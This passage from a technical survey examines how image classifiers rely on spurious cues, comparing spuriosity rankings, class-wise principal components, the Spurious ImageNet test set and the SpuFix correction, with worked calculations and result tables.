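Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on spurious cues depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained. They reason that 89 models with different designs and training methods mostly have trouble with the same classes, and that these models have ImageNet in common.

However, the comparison hardly varies the training data. It shows that the pattern of gaps stays fairly stable when the method changes, but measuring the influence of the data would require changing the data too. CLIP is a partial exception, and its weaker agreement fits the conclusion, but its training method also differed because it learned from captions instead of class labels. The variation between classes can't answer the question either, since classes differ in object size and label quality as well as in their cues.

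Two models' gaps can also be highly correlated but differ in size. If one model has gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points for three classes and another has gaps of 10, 20 and 40, the correlation is exactly 1, although the second model's gaps are twice as large. Even if the data determines which classes have a problem, the training method could still determine how serious it is.

Some medical imaging experiments do vary the data. Many medical classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet or on RadImageNet, a large collection of medical scans. *Source Matters* (2024) compared the two and found similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the networks pretrained on RadImageNet relied less on confounding cues. Both kinds of network still relied heavily on artificial noise in X-rays.

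*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) edited the pretraining data. Networks trained on the original RadImageNet relied little on fine detail, which protected them from a shortcut in the later task. When the researchers evened out the coarse and fine detail in RadImageNet, the network learned the shortcut. When they filtered ImageNet to limit how much fine detail the network could learn, it became about as resistant as one trained on the original RadImageNet, or more so. These results are better evidence that the data influences shortcut learning, because the researchers changed the data deliberately.

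*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study of four chest X-ray collections in which no network design performed consistently well on X-rays from a different source. That study, too, attributed the failures mainly to characteristics of the datasets. Training data clearly matter, but none of this work compares the effects of data and method on a common scale, so the claim that data matter "far more" remains unproven.

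### A new dataset with a new linear head

ImageNet required a lot of labelling, but Moayeri and colleagues describe a less laborious variant for other datasets. It keeps the robust ImageNet network and trains only a linear head.

1. The robust network turns every image of the new dataset into its 2,048 neural features.
2. The engineer fits a linear head that predicts the new classes from these features. With two classes, this takes about 4,000 weights.
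3. The head's weights and the average activations identify the most important features for each class, as in Salient ImageNet.
4. A person views the images that activate these features and decides which features are spurious.
5. The spuriosity formula then ranks the images of each class.

The engineer needs no adversarial training on the new data, which would be slow and might not work on a small dataset.

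Moayeri and colleagues applied the variant to Waterbirds, CelebA and UTKFace. Waterbirds is the easiest case, since the spurious cue is known to be the background, and a network trained on ImageNet has features for water and vegetation. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour. In the hair classification task, Moayeri and colleagues found what appeared to be a racial cue, a bias they describe as previously unknown.

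The finding is notable because Singla and Feizi had expected trouble with race and gender, which have no location in an image. It still needs a further check, because hair colour, skin tone and lighting vary together in photographs, and a neuron that responds to all three could look like a detector of race. The cue also belongs to the newly fitted head, so a different hair classifier may not use it. To help with the first problem, an engineer could use UTKFace's ethnicity labels to measure whether the neuron's activation follows ethnicity among faces photographed in similar light.

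*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) tested spuriosity rankings on two datasets with known biases. In UrbanCars, city cars usually appear in front of city backgrounds and beside objects such as fire hydrants. In a version of CelebA, age and gender are correlated with smiling. The correct order puts images with both cues first and those with neither last. Kendall's tau measures how well a ranking agrees with this order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated orders.

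| Method | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Spuriosity rankings | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Sebra needs no robust network or human labels. It assumes that images with strong spurious cues are the easiest to learn, removes each image from training once the model has learned it, and ranks the images by the order of removal. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that spuriosity rankings do worse because "background" consists of sky, terrain, lighting and more, each with its own neurons, so inspecting a few neurons per class covers only part of the cue.

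Kendall's tau may exaggerate the difference. The correct order has only four levels, so many images are tied, and the version of tau that Kappiyath and colleagues use can't reach 1 if a method gives every image a different rank. For example, if 90% of the images were on one level and the rest on another, a perfect ranking without ties would score only about 0.42. A method that places images in coarse groups can score higher, so Sebra would have an advantage if its groups were counted as ties.

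A third comparison avoids this problem. On BAR, a set of photographs of actions that usually happen in particular places, Kappiyath and colleagues trained one classifier on the images ranked lowest in spuriosity and another on those ranked highest. The difference in the classifiers' accuracy on unbiased test images was similar for the two methods, at 28.88 points for spuriosity rankings and 32.32 for Sebra, compared with 0.25 for a random order.

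### What ImageNet features miss in medical images

Fixed features can reveal a cue only if at least one neuron responds to it. A network trained on photographs of animals and household objects has features for water, but it is unlikely to have one for chest drains. These tubes are a typical spurious cue for a collapsed lung in X-rays because doctors insert them to treat the condition.

Robust ImageNet features can nevertheless be adequate for a medical task. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method to detect bone fractures, with frozen robust networks and a new linear layer. Five robust networks reached accuracies between 97.63% and 99.21%, compared with 93.48% for a standard one, though the networks also differed in design. The robust networks' maps also agreed better with the regions a clinician had marked. High accuracy shows that the features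 contain enough information about fractures, but not that they would reveal a spurious cue.

Features from medical training can do better on medical tasks. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) compared networks with frozen features on four diagnostic tasks. A ResNet-50 trained on RadImageNet ranked first overall and outperformed the same architecture trained on ImageNet, so the advantage came from the training.

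Another difficulty is that a model's summary of an image may not capture small marks. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added tiny dots, blurred patches and faint textures to X-rays and trained linear classifiers on frozen features to detect them. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. When each image was represented by a single summary vector, classifiers trained on features from five large models had AUCs between 0.500 and 0.524, where guessing gives 0.5. A standard ResNet-50 trained on natural images did no better.

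When Muthyala and colleagues took the five models' features only from the region with the mark, the AUC rose to nearly 1, so the information was present before the models combined the regions. Each ResNet-50 feature averages 49 grid cells, so a mark that fills one cell contributes only 1/49 of its local activation to the feature. A person who inspects neurons at this layer can't recover the information lost in the average.

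Muthyala and colleagues did not test robust networks, but a calculation suggests that adversarial training could make matters worse. The median calcification in one of their datasets measures about 28 by 28 pixels in an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024. Reduced to the 224 by 224 pixels of the robust ResNet-50, it measures about 6 by 6. If it differs from its surroundings by a tenth of the brightness range, the length of the change needed to erase it is

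$$\sqrt{6\times6\times3}\times0.1\approx1.04$$

This is well within the training radius of 3. An adversary can remove a faint mark of this size, so robust training discourages features that depend on it, whereas the lake around an otter was far too large to remove. Removing a bright letter of 10 by 10 pixels that differs by 0.8 would take a change of about 14, so a robust feature for it could survive. The robust network may therefore work better for conspicuous cues, such as printed labels, than for faint ones.

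In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) show that medical images also contain useful patterns that people can't see. They repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which used altered images and wrong labels, on five medical datasets. A classifier trained only on the invisible patterns reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Robust training lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. But after artificial changes such as blur and altered contrast, the robust model scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%.

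A standard medical classifier's performance may therefore drop sharply when these patterns change, and an auditor who looks only at robust features would not see why. Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the effect may be larger or smaller in full-size scans.

Inspecting single neurons also misses some visible cues. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a brightness artefact in chest X-rays that showed up when the researchers clustered the images, but not as an unusual neuron. None of these studies directly tested the variant that uses the fixed features of a robust ImageNet network, by planting a cue in medical images and then looking for it with those features.

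### Negative gaps and faulty labels

For some classes the gap is negative, meaning models do better on images without the spurious cue. Moayeri and colleagues found many such cases and used them to look for problems in the data.

One cause is a collision between classes. Suppose snow appears in some photographs of huskies and in nearly all photographs of dog sleds. Snow is then a spurious feature for both classes, but stronger evidence for "dog sled". A classifier that relies on snow will often mistake a husky in the snow for a sled but easily recognise a husky on a sofa. This reliance on snow makes the gap for "husky" negative.

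ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects. If a photograph of a husky and a sled is labeled "husky" and the classifier answers "dog sled", the answer counts as an error even though the sled is in the picture. Such photographs often rank high in spuriosity, because the second object may be the cue that the neuron detects.

A photograph may also have the wrong label. An empty lake labelled "otter" ranks at the top because its water feature is strong, and a classifier that correctly finds no otter is marked wrong, which lowers its accuracy on the high-ranked images. An engineer can look for all three problems by listing the classes with negative gaps and viewing the high-ranked images that several models misclassify. A wrong label needs correcting, a photograph with two objects needs a second label, and a collision calls for more photographs of the affected class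 with the shared cue, such as huskies in the snow.

A classifier can therefore have a gap near zero and still use the cue. Water might help it recognise some otters but lead it to mistake others for beavers, so the two effects cancel out.

Label errors can also appear at the low-spuriosity end of the list. A picture of a sofa labelled "otter" shows neither an otter nor water, so its spuriosity is low. Kappiyath and colleagues found that their method, which ranks hard images as the least spurious, placed mislabelled images and outliers at that end. This makes them easy to find, but an engineer who used the lowest-ranked images as counterexamples without checking them would include the errors.

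### Refitting the head on low-ranked images

Engineers can also use the ranking to choose training data for repairing a classifier. Moayeri and colleagues kept a classifier's features fixed and refit its linear head on images with low spuriosity. This largely closed the spurious gap with little loss of overall accuracy. The repair takes little work because it changes only the last layer and uses images the engineer already has.

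Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried a similar repair with their detector-based ranking, using 100 images per class. Heads trained on the least spurious images had steadier accuracy across the ranking and did best on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. But heads trained on random or middle-ranked images had a better balance of accuracy on ordinary and difficult photographs. Heads trained on the most spurious images tolerated noise better than those trained on the least spurious, even when the noise was in the background. An engineer should therefore test a refitted head on ordinary and altered images as well as on the spurious gap.

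## Spurious ImageNet: principal components and images that show only the cue

Spuriosity rankings compare photographs with the same class label, so they don't show what a classifier does when the cue appears without the object. A classifier that recognises otters well might still label a photograph of an empty lake "otter". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues look for cues that cause such mistakes. They examine combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, and they test classifiers on real photographs that contain the cue but not the object.

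### Cues that trigger a class on their own

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class prediction without the object, as when a classifier predicts "hummingbird" from a bird feeder alone. They don't treat every spurious feature as a fault, since people also use context to recognise things.

Let $O_c$ be the set of images that show an object of class $c$, and $Q$ the set of images that contain the cue. A harmful cue can cause two kinds of error.

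In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts $c$ for images in $Q$ but outside $O_c$. For example, it labels empty bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Test accuracy may not suffer, because the usual test photographs rarely show the cue alone. The fault therefore tends to appear only after deployment.

A spurious shared feature is a cue that two classes have in common, such as the snow that appears with both huskies and dog sleds. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier predicts "fireboat" for many fountains with a jet. This error lowers test accuracy for "fountain", so an engineer who looks only at the results for "fireboat" will miss it.

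The same cue can cause both errors. Parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees, and the classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird". An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes, and none of them is "bird feeder", so it has no correct answer for an empty feeder. The photographs of bees are the clearest evidence of a fault because "bee" is one of the classes.

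### From neurons to components

Because a cue may activate several neurons and a neuron may respond to several cues, Neuhaus and colleagues look for directions in feature space along which the images of one class differ most. Their method, class-wise neural PCA, applies principal component analysis to each class separately.

1. For class $c$, they multiply each neural feature by its weight in the linear head. This gives a vector $\psi_c(x)$ with the neurons' contributions $w_{cj}R_j(x)$ to the logit $z_c(x)$.
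2. They compute the average $\bar\psi_c$ over the training images of the class and subtract it. A positive entry now means that a neuron contributes more than usual for this class.
3. They compute the covariance matrix, summing over the training images $x_i$ of the class:

$$\Sigma_c=\sum_i\big(\psi_c(x_i)-\bar\psi_c\big)\big(\psi_c(x_i)-\bar\psi_c\big)^{T}$$

An entry of this matrix is large and positive if the contributions of two neurons tend to rise and fall together.

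4. They diagonalise the matrix, which yields 2,048 eigenvectors $v_1, v_2,\dots$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The images vary most along $v_1$, then along $v_2$, and so on.
5. They express the centred vector in these new directions:

$$\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c=\sum_l \langle \psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c,\,v_l\rangle\,v_l$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding up all the entries on both sides turns this equation into a statement about the logit. If $\mathbf 1$ is the vector whose entries are all 1, then

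$$z_c(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{cl}(x)+\langle\mathbf 1,\bar\psi_c\rangle+b_c,\qquad \alpha_{cl}(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c,\,v_l\rangle$$

The last two terms of the logit are the same for every image. The number $\alpha_{cl}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$.

Suppose two neurons respond to feeders, and their contributions to "hummingbird" vary equally and tend to rise together. The first eigenvector is then $(0.707, 0.707)$. For a photograph with a large feeder, the two contributions are 1.8 and 1.2 above the class average. Their projection onto the first eigenvector is $0.707\times(1.8+1.2)=2.12$, and the eigenvector's entries add up to 1.414, so the component contributes $1.414\times2.12=3.0$. The second eigenvector, $(0.707,-0.707)$, has entries that add up to zero, so its component contributes nothing. An auditor who looked at components would therefore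 see the feeder's whole effect in one inspection, instead of inspecting the feeder once for each neuron.

Because of the subtraction in step 2, a cue that was equally strong in every training photograph of a class would go entirely into the constant terms, and no component would represent it. Singla and Feizi's method, which ranks neurons by average contribution, would have a better chance of finding such a cue. In practice, most cues vary in strength. The feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and another 15% show part of one, so a cue can be harmful even if most training images of the class don't contain it.

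### Growing the cue from a grey image

To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues show the training photographs with the highest $\alpha_{cl}$ and generate an additional image. They start from a uniformly grey picture $g$ and search for the change that raises the component's contribution most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 30}\;\alpha_{cl}(g+\delta)$$

The search takes 200 gradient steps. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, moves every colour value by about 0.08, or 20 of 256 brightness levels. That length is ten times the radius used to train the robust models in the Singla papers, but much less than the 500 that Barlow allows. The researchers chose a small limit to avoid the exaggerated patterns that feature attacks produce.

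A grey image contains neither the cue nor the object, unlike the photographs that a feature attack exaggerates. If the search produces a feeder without a bird, and the model still classifies the image as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

This step requires a robust model because the search would produce only noise in a standard one. Neuhaus and colleagues use a ResNet-50 from Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022). *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, the paper it comes from, altered photographs until a classifier's prediction changed, which required robust models for the same reason. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) had already described L2 robustness as necessary for such alterations and included an example where they failed on a standard model.

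The other steps don't depend on robustness. Anyone can compute the components of a standard network, and Neuhaus and colleagues write that components and photographs are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature. They use the generated image mainly to judge whether the feature is harmful. They didn't test how many cues their labellers would have found without the image or with a standard network, so their results don't show how much robustness contributed to the search.

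### Thirteen hours of labelling

With 1,000 classes and 2,048 components each, there were too many components to inspect them all. The variance falls quickly from one component to the next, so Neuhaus and colleagues generated images only for the 128 components of each class with the most variance. They kept the ten whose images gave the highest probability for the class. The search that generated each image had raised only the component's own contribution, so a high probability was not guaranteed.

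A machine learning researcher then looked at the generated image and the five strongest training photographs for each component, along with heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the generated image mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class;
- the five photographs consistently showed the same thing;
- the heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

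Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these, and the team dropped any the two disagreed on, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

By comparison, the crowd workers' labels for the 5,000 neurons in Salient ImageNet took an estimated 310 hours. Much of the time saved comes from using one expert instead of five workers, but the expert had less than five seconds per component. The second person saw only the components that the expert had marked, so this check could remove false alarms but not recover cues the expert had missed.

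### Components or single neurons?

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the most important neurons for a class often respond to the same thing. To compare the two methods on the same model, they computed components for Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 and compared the top five components with the top five neurons. For "hummingbird", the five neurons picked out similar groups of photographs, and none revealed the feeder. The five components picked out more varied groups, including one with feeders.

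To compare all 1,000 classes, they took the five photographs that most strongly activated each neuron or component, then counted the pairs of neurons or components within each class that had a photograph in common. The table shows the three classes with the most such pairs for each method.

| Class | Shared pairs, neurons | Shared pairs, components |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | 28 | 0 |
| King snake | 24 | 1 |
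| Groom | 24 | 1 |
| Lumbermill | 0 | 10 |
| Barbershop | 6 | 8 |
| English foxhound | 1 | 5 |

For "badger", three of the neurons had the same five photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues also used three measures of visual similarity to compare each photograph with the most similar one from another neuron or component. The components were more varied than the neurons on all three measures. Neuhaus and colleagues caution that two of these measures were designed to compare versions of the same image and may mean little for unrelated ones.

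The rows for "lumbermill" and "barbershop" show the limits of the argument. Eigenvectors are orthogonal by construction, but the things people recognise in photographs need not be, so two components can both respond to tree trunks, and one component can combine two cues.

The name "bird feeder", for example, describes only part of what that component responds to. When the researchers used the component to search OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million photographs, many of the results for "hummingbird" showed red flowers. They attribute this partly to the lack of hummingbird feeders in the collection, but the generated image also had features of red flowers. An engineer who collected new photographs of empty feeders would not address the component's response to flowers.

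Neurons with similar photographs may still respond to different things. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used an image generator to produce realistic pictures that activate a chosen neuron. In a standard network, it found four neurons that all respond to water, but each responded strongly only to its own type. An auditor with five photographs per neuron might have missed the difference. So the overlap that Neuhaus and colleagues measured is a problem for the person inspecting the neurons, but may be less of one for the network.

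Independent evidence also suggests that the choice between neurons and directions depends on the network. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) scored neurons by how much they respond to the background and fitted linear classifiers to those that respond least. With a ResNet-50, a classifier using the best 50 neurons had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than one using all of them. With DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, dropping neurons made the results worse, most likely because its individual neurons mix spurious and non-spurious content. Single neurons are therefore a reasonable unit for the ResNet-50 models in this line of work, but newer networks may require directions.

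### 630 features against 322

Singla and colleagues reported more spurious features using neurons (630 in 357 classes) than Neuhaus and colleagues did using principal components (322 in 233 classes). The difference is even larger relative to the number examined, because Singla and colleagues examined only five neurons per class, while Neuhaus and colleagues examined ten components.

The two totals count different things. Singla and colleagues looked for any spurious feature and settled each label by majority vote. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful features, and they also required the cue to dominate an image generated from a grey starting image. Duplicates also inflate the larger total, 630. Four of the five neurons for "groom" have nearly the same photographs, yet workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, so one pattern adds three to the total. Three of those four labels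 were decided by a vote of three to two. The principal components for "groom", by contrast, revealed a bride, ceiling lights and trees.

Counting classes avoids the duplicates. The neuron method reports spurious features in 357 classes and the component method in 233, so at least 124 classes have one reported only by the neuron method. In the other direction, Neuhaus and colleagues list 46 of the 100 classes in their test set for which they say the neuron method found nothing, including "koala", "freight car" and "mountain bike". Their list also includes "hamper", for which Singla and colleagues did report a spurious feature, so 46 may be slightly too high.

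Neuhaus and colleagues say that components would also do better under the weaker criteria. They support this with examples and with the measurements of variety, but they don't report how many components would be labelled spurious under the crowd workers' rules. Until there is such a count, the best reading is that each method finds cues the other misses. An engineer who wants a long list of possible spurious cues should use both methods, and one who wants the cues most likely to cause false predictions should start with the components.

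### Photographs without the object

A picture generated from a grey start shows how the robust model responds to an artificial image, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that would trigger the same prediction in other models. For some components, they sorted OpenImages by $\alpha_{cl}$ and examined the top 625 photographs that the robust model assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the object and that three standard classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car"). Some showed another ImageNet object. For example, all four models assigned a photograph of a grasshopper among leaves to "koala".

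These photographs avoid the main weaknesses of the noise test in Salient ImageNet because they are unaltered and don't depend on the accuracy of a heatmap. They also test directly whether the cue alone misleads the classifier, whereas a drop in accuracy under noise shows only that the cue helps the classifier recognise the object.

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the 322 features, one per class, with 75 photographs each. The rule for including a photograph was looser. At least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class, and two people had to agree that the photograph showed the cue but not the object. The classifiers were the robust ResNet-50 and three standard networks, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B.

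The score for a classifier compares these photographs with the ordinary test photographs of the class. Let $V_c$ be the test photographs and $Q_c$ the ones that show only the cue. If $p_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, then, ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_c=\frac{1}{|V_c|\,|Q_c|}\sum_{v\in V_c}\sum_{q\in Q_c}\mathbb 1\big[p_c(v)>p_c(q)\big]$$

A classifier's score for a class is the share of pairs in which the photograph with the object gets a higher probability for that class than the photograph with only the cue. Each class has 50 test photographs and 75 cue photographs, which make 3,750 pairs. A classifier that never depends on the cue should reach 1. A classifier that scores 0.5 on hummingbirds can't tell them from empty feeders, and below 0.5 it tends to give the feeders the higher probability. The overall score is the mean over the 100 classes.

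### Scores of robust and standard models

The table shows selected results. ImageNet-1k is the usual version, with 1,000 classes. The larger ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes, and engineers often train a network on it before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | ImageNet-1k | 57.9 | 0.651 |
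| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | Other large collections | 89.8 | 0.919 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |

Every model relies on at least some of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in the robust one. This is the best evidence so far that robust features can reveal faults in standard classifiers, because it comes from those classifiers' predictions on real photographs.

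The ConvNeXt-L models differ only in their training data, and pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the mean AUC from 0.803 to 0.910. Some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it learns to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Fine-tuning removed part of the gain, reducing the mean AUC from 0.943 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues report the same drop for several other networks, including the Swin networks, but their own figures show that the Swin networks improved with fine-tuning. Swin-B, for example, rose from 0.808 to 0.877.

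They conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set. The ConvNeXt-L results show that the data matter a great deal, but the way a network is designed and trained must matter too. Among standard networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, scores range from 0.748 to 0.882, a larger difference than the gain from ImageNet-21k. ResNet-101 scored well below ResNet-50 despite its higher accuracy.

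*SpurLens* examined the same 100 classes in language models that accept images, most of which did not learn from ImageNet labels alone. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 32 possible cues per class and looked for the one with the largest accuracy gap. For the fish "tench", this was a net for Qwen2-VL, a fishing rod for LLaVA and reeds for GPT-4o-mini. Selecting the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates its size, and which cue ranks first depends partly on chance. Even so, the differences suggest that a cue found in one model may not be the most important one in another.

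### What lowers the AUC

The robust model has the lowest score in the table, but it was also used to choose the photographs. Every photograph ranked high on one of its components, and it was one of the four classifiers whose predictions decided whether a photograph qualified. Its score would therefore be low even if it relied on the cues no more than other models do. The other three classifiers, all standard networks, have the same disadvantage to a lesser degree, and ConvNeXt-L may share it because it is a larger version of one of them. The robust network of Singla and Feizi was not used in the selection and still scored only 0.651, but its design and training resemble those of the other robust network, so the same photographs may be unusually likely to mislead it.

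Low accuracy also reduces the AUC. Suppose a classifier gives every test photograph it recognises a higher probability than any cue photograph, and that the test photographs it fails to recognise are no better than even against the cue photographs. If its accuracy is $a$, its AUC is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}$$

For an accuracy of 57.4% this is 0.787, and for 84.8% it is 0.924. The actual scores of the robust ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are lower by 0.157 and 0.121. On this rough calculation, most of the difference between the two models comes from the robust model's weakness at recognising objects. The calculation uses accuracy on all 1,000 classes and may be off for these 100, but it shows that the mean AUC doesn't measure reliance on cues alone. By contrast, accuracy explains little of ConvNeXt-L's gain from ImageNet-21k. Its accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which would raise the AUC by about 0.01,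 but its AUC rose by 0.107.

A high AUC can be misleading too, because it compares probabilities and ignores which class has the highest one. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose cue is handwriting, yet it assigns more than 70% of the handwriting photographs to "quill". It is only a little less confident about them than about real quills. For "puck", Neuhaus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69, with every cue photograph assigned to the class. The puck in an ice hockey photograph is usually tiny or out of sight, and they conclude that the model never learned to recognise it. An engineer should therefore report both the AUC and the share of cue photographs that a model assigns to the class.

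The 100 cues aren't a random sample. OpenImages had to contain enough photographs of each cue, and those photographs had to fool at least two classifiers, so the scores apply to cues already known to be strong. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) proposes generating photographs that show only the cue instead of filtering existing ones. The images would then no longer depend on what a collection contains, but a generator trained on web images may have learned the same associations and, for example, add a hummingbird to a picture of a feeder.

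### Subtracting the component

If a component really represents a harmful cue, removing its contribution should prevent some of the false predictions. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with a correction called SpuFix. Let $H_c$ be the set of components labelled spurious for class $c$. The corrected logit is

$$z_c^{\text{fix}}(x)=z_c(x)-\sum_{l\in H_c}\max\{\alpha_{cl}(x),\,0\}$$

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder has a logit of 9 for "hummingbird" and 7.5 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 3 to the "hummingbird" logit. SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 6, so the model predicts "bee". SpuFix leaves negative contributions unchanged because the opposite end of a component can represent something else.

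The correction needs no new labels and no retraining. On the robust model, it raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, and 95 of the 100 classes improved. For "flagpole", whose cue is the American flag, the AUC rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Part of this drop came from classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the object is often not visible in the cropped test photographs and the model had been right only because of the cue.

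This gain is partly circular because SpuFix subtracts the same quantity that the researchers used to find the photographs. To avoid this circularity, they collected ten more photographs each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole" without consulting any model. The robust model assigned 21 of these 30 photographs to the wrong class suggested by the cue before the correction and seven after it. This is a large drop, though the sample is small.

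To transfer the correction to a standard classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues have to find the cue among that classifier's own features. They centre its weighted features $\tilde\psi_c$ in the same way and compute

$$b_{cl}\;\propto\;\sum_i \alpha_{cl}(x_i)\,\big(\tilde\psi_c(x_i)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_c\big)$$

scaled to length 1. Training photographs with a strong feeder, according to the robust model, pull this direction towards their features, and photographs without one push it away. The result is the direction whose values vary most closely with the robust component. These directions need not be at right angles, so the method includes an adjustment that prevents it from subtracting the same evidence twice.

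The formula produces a direction even if the standard classifier does not use the cue, so the only way to tell whether anything has transferred is to check the effect on that classifier's predictions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of the gap to a perfect AUC that the correction closes.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Share of distance covered |
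|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, fine-tuned | 0.910 | 0.913 | 3% |

SpuFix raised the scores of nearly all standard models with a 1,000-class head and lowered none, usually reducing accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The robust components therefore have some counterpart in standard models. But the gains are small even for models with plenty of room to improve, such as ConvNeXt-L. These models are sensitive to the cue photographs, so most of that sensitivity must come through features that the transferred direction doesn't capture. This agrees with the earlier evidence from Barlow that single robust features describe a standard model's failures less well than a robust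 model's.

Neuhaus and colleagues didn't include a control that subtracts a core component or a random direction in the same way. They also didn't compute components from the standard model, label them and subtract those. If subtracting those worked much better, it would mean that a robust model is useful for recognising a cue, but the repair should use the audited model's own features.

Augustin and colleagues also tested the components by adding the cue to images of other classes. They used their image generator to raise a component's contribution to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no part of a shark appeared, but the prediction became "great white shark" even though a fireboat or an alligator was still in view. They show only a few such examples, but because the original object stays in place, the new prediction is hard to explain by anything other than the change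 in the water.

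## Whether adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues

Barlow, Salient ImageNet and SpuFix identify cues in a robust model and apply them to a standard one. This works best if the two models rely on the same cues to a similar degree. If adversarial training makes a network depend more on backgrounds, an auditor who ranks cues by their importance to the robust model will report some that hardly matter to the standard model. Robust models had the lowest scores on Spurious ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust model to choose the photographs, so the scores are not conclusive evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues.

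Adversarial training may not reduce reliance on spurious cues, because the robust features it teaches a network to use can themselves be spurious. The word "robust" has two meanings in this literature. For Ilyas and colleagues, a robust feature stays informative under small, worst-case changes to the image. Researchers who study shifts in the data call a feature robust if it stays informative on photographs from a new source. Water is robust in the first sense but not the second, because it no longer helps identify otters when they appear on land. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the second sense when it gives backgrounds as an example of "non-robust attributes or features".

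### A model with two inputs

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses a linear model to explain why adversarial training might favour spurious cues. In the simplest case, the model predicts a number $y$ from a core feature and a spurious feature that both equal $y$. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions, so (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the same loss in ordinary training.

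Now suppose an attacker can change the two inputs by a total L2 length of up to 0.2. If the weights are (1, 0), the best attack moves the core feature by 0.2, and the prediction is wrong by 0.2. If the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the best attack moves each input by about 0.141, and the prediction is wrong by about 0.141. In general, the largest possible error is the maximum L2 change times the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 for (1, 0) and about 0.707 for (0.5, 0.5), so adversarial training favors (0.5, 0.5).

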